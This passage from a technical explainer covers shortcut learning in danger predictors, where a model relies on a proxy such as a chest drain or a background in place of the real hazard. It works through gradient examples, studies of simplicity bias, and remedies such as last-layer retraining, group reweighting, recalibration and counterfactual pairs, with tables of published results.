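| Does the output depend on a known feature? | Erasure, with random directions as a control | Feature labels, access to the representation, and cases where proxy and hazard disagree | That the feature matters, as opposed to something erased with it |
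| Which part of the representation carries a difference? | Activation swapping | Counterfactual pairs and access to the representation | That no other part carries it, or that the pair differed in only one way |
| Can a direction change the output? | Steering | A direction and access to the representation | That the model relies on the direction for ordinary inputs |
| Does the output depend on one learned feature? | Deleting a sparse autoencoder feature | A trained autoencoder and access to the representation | That the feature's name is right |
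| Does the score respond to the hazard or to the proxy? | Counterfactual editing | Inputs that someone can edit and check | That the edit changed nothing else |
| Does encoding a characteristic make a model less fair? | Shortcut testing | Labels for the characteristic and the means to train many models | How strong the shortcut is |
| Where might an unknown proxy be? | Saliency maps | Test images and people to review them | That the highlighted feature affected the score |

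## Training conditions that favour the hazard

Erasure and edited X-rays can reveal a shortcut only after training has produced one. Training can produce a shortcut even when the hazard is visible and predicts the label perfectly, and relying on a proxy could not make a model more accurate. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and the early steps follow whichever feature reduces the errors fastest, which may be a proxy.

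### Why the proxy's weight grows first

A model with two inputs shows how this happens. Let y be 1 for a dangerous case and −1 for a safe one. The hazard h always equals y, and the proxy z equals y in 95% of cases. The proxy's values are also ten times as large, much as a background covers more of a photograph than the bird in front of it. The model is a logistic regression, which works like the output layer of a typical network:

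score = w × h + v × 10z

Training lowers the average log loss, log(1 + exp(−y × score)). Each case changes the weights in proportion to its error signal,

e = 1 / (1 + exp(y × score))

which is 0.5 when the score is zero and close to 0 once the model is confidently right. The pull on w is the average of e × y × h, and the pull on v is the average of e × y × 10z.

Both weights start at zero. The gradient for w then has magnitude 0.5, and the gradient for v has magnitude 0.5 × 10 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 4.5. Because v also multiplies an input 10 times as large, after one small step the proxy contributes 90 times as much to the score as the hazard does. The table shows the two contributions, w and 10v, as training continues.

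| Stage | Hazard's contribution | Proxy's contribution | Error signal where proxy is right | Error signal where proxy is wrong | Pull on hazard's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model has learned the proxy | about 0 | 2.94 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Hazard catches up | 1.81 | 1.81 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Once the model has learned the proxy, it has almost no error left on 95% of cases, and the gradient on the hazard's weight is less than a fifth of its earlier size. Until the hazard contributes more than the proxy to the model's output, the model gets every case where the two disagree wrong, and it would be right only 5% of the time if the link between proxy and danger reversed. A proxy that is less noisy than the hazard has a similar advantage even when both have the same scale. If the hazard's sign were right in only 90% of cases, its initial gradient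 would be 0.40, compared with 0.45 for a proxy of the same scale.

A model with only two inputs, the hazard and its proxy, eventually learns the hazard, because nothing else can explain the cases where the proxy is wrong. In real data, other inputs can be used to fit those exceptions. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, 2023) used nearly the same set-up, with a proxy that was right 90% of the time, but added 298 inputs of random noise. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 training cases, the model was right on all of them, but on fewer than 40% of new cases in which the proxy's link to danger was reversed. It had used the noise to memorise the hundred or so exceptions, so there were no training errors left that learning the hazard could correct. Puli and colleagues proved that log loss favours this result when the proxy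 is predictive enough, its values are large enough and there is enough noise. This is because training moves towards the smallest weights that separate the classes, and a proxy with values ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that, in a simplified neural network with two overlapping features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

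### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be easy to learn because it takes little computation. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to measure this, with one simple feature and several complex ones. A single cut-off on the simple feature separated the classes with 95% accuracy. Along each complex feature, the classes alternated in seven bands, so a network needed six cut-offs, but these separated the classes with 100% accuracy. Networks trained on all the features were about 95% accurate. Shuffling the complex features among cases made no difference, while shuffling the simple one reduced accuracy to chance. The networks could have learned the complex features, because they reached 100% when the researchers removed the simple one. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs solved the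 problem.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found the same preference using pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. When the circle was larger, a standard image network relied too heavily on its colour, even if the square's colour was the better guide. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, and purely linear models had little. Puli and colleagues did find the preference in a linear model, and the results may differ because the linear models in this study had no noise inputs with which to memorise exceptions.

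The amount of training data also affects whether a model learns the hazard or a proxy. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting both the rule and its errors. In the 95% example, the proxy leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty per case. If a rule for the hazard left none but took 1,000 more bits to state, it would give the shorter description only with more than about 3,500 cases. Networks followed this pattern on a partly artificial benchmark. But more data does not always help, because a small dataset can keep a network from learning the unreliable feature when that feature is the complex one.

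These experiments mostly use artificial data because features are hard to define in other data, as *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes. The experiments show that a network can completely ignore a visible hazard, but this probably happens less often than they suggest.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network may encode the hazard even when its output doesn't reflect it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy on birds with the wrong background was 38.4%. Replacing the backgrounds with plain grey raised this to 94%, almost matching the accuracy of a network trained on balanced pictures. The network had learned to recognise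 the birds but gave the background too much weight.

That network had trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, so it may already have learned to recognise birds. The researchers therefore also trained new networks on pairs of pictures, with a simple digit above a harder image. When the digit matched the label in every training pair, the networks misclassified every test pair in which it did not. A probe could still identify the harder image from the representation if it showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it showed a car or a truck, a pairing with digits that Shah and colleagues had also used. When the digit did not match the label in as few as 1% of training pairs, the probe succeeded with all three kinds of image.

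Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the usual way, then replaced its output layer with one trained on a small dataset in which the proxy and the label were unrelated. The repair took minutes because they left the rest of the network unchanged.

The table compares this method with ordinary training and three other remedies, on Waterbirds and on public comments labelled for toxicity. The comments are grouped by their label and by which identity they mention. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

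| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Toxic comments, worst group | Toxic comments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 98.1% | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| Equal numbers from each group | 89.1% | – | – | – |
| Train twice, with more weight on difficult cases | 86.7% | 93.3% | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| More weight on the worst group | 91.4% | 93.5% | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| New last layer on balanced data | 92.9% | 94.2% | 70.1% | 87.2% |

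A new last layer did as well in the worst group as methods that retrain the whole network. It is therefore worth finding out where a danger predictor's fault lies before choosing a remedy. If a probe trained on balanced data can detect the hazard, a few hundred well-chosen cases may be enough to repair the output. If it can't, no new output layer will help, and the developer needs different training or another sensor, as with the wax that the colour camera could not measure. In that case, thermal images used only during training were enough to make the robot lift the pan.

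Retraining only the last layer has limits even when the representation contains the right information. Image networks tend to classify by texture, and Kirichenko and colleagues tried to correct this with pictures whose texture had been scrambled. When shape and texture disagreed, the original network followed shape 21.4% of the time. A new last layer raised this to 34.0% but reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. A network trained entirely on the altered pictures followed shape 81.4% of the time. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst-performing group but leaves models susceptible to proxies. Noise may be one reason: *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) cites a theoretical analysis in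 which networks learn the intended feature well only if the noise in it is small, and the signs of early sepsis are much noisier than the shape of a bird.

### The price of balance

The simplest remedy in the table is to use equal numbers of examples from each group, which makes the proxy useless for predicting the label but can discard much of the data. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training pictures, so a balanced set has only 224 of the original 4,795. That was enough for a network already trained on other photographs. In judging whether one sentence contradicts another, balancing raised accuracy in the worst group only from 65.9% to 68.9%.

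Reweighting keeps all the data. If L_g is the average loss in group g and p_g is the group's share of the cases, ordinary training minimises the sum of p_g × L_g. Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the largest L_g by giving more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. On the sentence task, it reached 77.7% accuracy in the worst group.

Average accuracy fell with every method for which it was published. Training a new last layer raised the error rate on the toxic-comment data from 7.9% to 12.8%. Some loss is unavoidable if the proxy is useful evidence in the training data, because the model stops using that evidence. The loss is worth accepting for a pneumothorax detector, because the cases where the proxy fails include untreated patients, who have no chest drain. It is harder to justify for a filter whose users will keep writing much as they did in the training data.

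All of this also requires someone to identify the proxy and label it, at least in a small dataset. Labelling the proxy does not guarantee success. Fomin knew the source of every prompt, but seven remedies hardly improved the request probes.

### Recalibrating a pneumothorax detector

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, corrected the model's scores. They built training sets in which 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a chest drain, as did 25% of the other patients. If the two groups are the same size, 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without one have a pneumothorax. When a patient's lungs give no evidence either way, a model that learns these rates will give a score of 0.75 if the patient has a drain and 0.25 if not.

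The correction converts each group's scores to a common rate. For a score r from a group with rate π, and a common rate of one half, it is

new score = (r / π) / [r / π + (1 − r) / (1 − π)]

Both uninformative patients now score 0.5. A healthy patient with a drain who had scored 0.6 would now score 0.33, and a patient with an undrained pneumothorax who had scored 0.4 would now score 0.67, so the patient with the pneumothorax correctly ranks higher. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate curve to each group's scores on validation data, weighting the cases to remove the difference in rates.

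The researchers tested the models on two comparisons. In the aligned comparison, the patients with a pneumothorax had drains and the others did not, so the drain pointed to the right answer. In the misaligned comparison, it pointed to the wrong answer. The table gives AUCs for CheXpert images. The researchers trained all of DenseNet, a conventional network, but left the representations of the foundation models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, unchanged.

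| Model and method | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| DenseNet, new last layer on balanced data | 0.806 | 0.452 |
| DenseNet, penalty for encoding the drain | 0.691 | 0.675 |
| DenseNet, recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, ordinary training | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedSigLIP, recalibrated | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight, ordinary training | 0.898 | 0.642 |
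| MedImageInsight, recalibrated | 0.730 | 0.893 |

Ordinary training made the model rely heavily on drains, and replacing the last layer only partly fixed this. Recalibration worked better without any retraining, which shows that the original scores still contained information about the lungs. The foundation models relied less on drains from the start, and recalibration overcorrected them, so they did better when the drain was misleading.

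The gain from 0.226 to 0.73 is limited in scope. Each group's curve normally preserves the order of scores within that group, so recalibration can't improve the model's ranking of undrained patients by their likelihood of pneumothorax. It does help a hospital that applies one threshold to everybody, because more of the undrained cases will pass it.

The method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, so a hospital would have to record this or run a drain detector. Kina and Petersen labelled most of their CheXpert images with their own detector, which had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 images, and kept only its most confident predictions. The final test set had 100 images, 25 of each kind, so an AUC of 0.73 is uncertain by roughly 0.14 in either direction. The smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

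### What success under many changes would prove

Recalibration deals with only one proxy, which somebody has already identified. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that a model able to cope with every possible change in its surroundings must have learned, at least approximately, what causes what.

In their theorem, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Its regret is how far its average utility falls below the best possible. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as putting a ruler in every photograph. A mixture applies several interventions, each with a fixed probability. If the agent knows which mixture is in force and its regret never exceeds δ under any mixture, its decisions contain enough information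 to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. The errors in the reconstructed probabilities are zero when δ is zero and grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its decision. As a simple illustration, imagine an agent that has to guess whether a patient has a tumour without seeing the patient. An intervention gives the patient a tumour with probability q and otherwise changes nothing. If the natural rate is p, the best guess switches from "no" to "yes" when

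q + (1 − q) × p = 0.5

If an agent switches at q = 0.375, its estimate of p is 0.2. If it still switches there after someone adds a ruler to every photograph, the rulers have not changed its estimate of the tumour risk.

The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on how the world is distributed, so no fixed answer is always best. It has rare exceptions, in which a variable's effects happen to cancel out. It also assumes that the decision doesn't change the part of the world that the utility depends on. This is true of a classifier whose output nobody acts on, but not of a safety critic that stops a robot or an alert that leads to treatment. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to cases where this second assumption fails.

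The most demanding assumption is that the agent does well under every mixture of local interventions. A predictor tested on one distribution has passed only one such test. Data from one distribution generally can't even establish the direction of cause and effect. The counts of rulers and tumours would be the same whether tumours led doctors to fetch rulers or rulers somehow caused tumours. Adding a ruler would have different effects in the two cases, but a given model would have the same accuracy on the existing photographs in both, so a high score there is no evidence that the model has learned the right causal direction.

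Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment. To keep making good decisions, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects the disease. The pneumonia models that rated asthma as protective lacked this knowledge, and nothing in their test data required it. The theorem shows that a model can't succeed everywhere without such knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee that varied training will supply it. Handling a smaller range of changes probably requires less causal knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that different kinds of generalisation require different degrees of it.

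### Pairs, comparisons and varied environments

Developers can't train on every intervention, but they can add cases in which either the proxy or the hazard is present without the other. Counterfactual pairs do this most directly. Suppose the two-input model trains on a dangerous case and a safe one that both contain the proxy. At the start of training, the two cases' updates to the proxy's weight cancel, while their updates to the hazard's weight add up. If the model has already learned the proxy, the safe case has an error signal of 0.95 and the dangerous one 0.05, so the pair lowers the proxy's weight sharply.

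Good pairs are difficult to make. For example, an editor that enlarges the heart whenever it adds another disease would teach the model that association too. Dixon and colleagues applied the same idea more loosely by adding harmless passages containing identity terms, which narrowed the gap in false alarms.

Another option is to choose the most informative cases from existing data. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, trained reward models on comparisons between recorded attempts at small grid tasks. In one task, the agent crossed a row of lava to reach a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water became still when the agent stopped, and in successful attempts the agent stopped at the goal, so a reward model could mistake still water for success. Their method selected for ranking whichever attempt would most reduce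 the uncertainty in the model's weights, without anyone having to identify the water as a misleading cue.

Agents trained on the resulting rewards had an average return of 17.65 on this task, compared with 8.70 for ordinary comparisons, mostly because fewer runs learned the wrong goal. But each method had only five runs, the statistical evidence was fairly weak, and the gain on a task with doors was negligible (1.67 against 1.58). The method also requires some recorded attempts in which the agent stops in the wrong place.

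More varied environments should help for the same reason, as CoinRun agents did far better on new levels after training on 10,000 levels than on 100. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested ways to make agents safer when developers have only a few training environments. In small grids with one square of lava, even agents trained on 1,000 grids walked into the lava on some new grids. Averaging nine agents reduced these deaths. A separate classifier that blocked dangerous moves also reduced them, but with more than 100 training grids it made the agent solve fewer new grids, possibly because it blocked too many safe moves.

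In a simplified CoinRun with 10 to 200 training levels, averaging five agents did not significantly reduce deaths. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the delay between a dangerous action and the death was responsible, since an agent that jumps towards lava can't change course in the air. Disagreement among the agents' value functions helped predict a death one step ahead, but it was less helpful ten steps ahead, although an earlier warning would have been more useful.

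Developers who know how a proxy arises can also vary its cause. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) consider a self-driving car that has encountered heavy traffic only in daylight, because human activity follows the sun. They trained models to perform well under the worst-case change in such a hidden cause. On eight driving and robot-arm tasks, their method beat all the alternatives they tried. They also proved that for some tasks, training against unstructured noise loses at least an eighth of the maximum reward in that worst case, however much noise the developer allows for.

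### Remedies for proxies that nobody has named

If a proxy is a separate input, identifying it is nearly enough to stop a model from relying on it. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that ignores such inputs by design and removes at least 99.8% of the performance gap they cause. But proxies such as a chest drain or a style of phrasing are not separate inputs, and often nobody has noticed them.

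Some methods therefore try to change how models learn proxies. *Gradient Starvation* proposes penalising large output scores instead of large weights. This stops the model from becoming very confident based on the proxy, so the easy cases continue to supply an error signal. Puli and colleagues similarly use loss functions that start to rise again once the model classifies a case correctly by more than a set margin. This discourages the model from being far more confident where the proxy is right than where it is wrong.

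*Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) goes further by suppressing whatever the early layers learn quickly, to make room for more complex features. This would be a mistake if the hazard were the simple feature, as the saws in CoinRun probably were. The paper addresses this risk by using errors on other data to set the strength of the suppression.

Such measurements often bring the naming problem back. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods of this kind use data with labelled groups to choose their settings, even when training does not. A developer without those labels would have to choose by ordinary accuracy, which favours the shortcut. In tests without any labels for the proxy, Puli and colleagues' loss functions still did better than ordinary training and methods that train twice. Their theory, however, covers tasks in which the intended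 feature completely determines the label. This is nearly true of classifying hair colour in a photograph, but not of predicting sepsis from a patient's condition several hours earlier.
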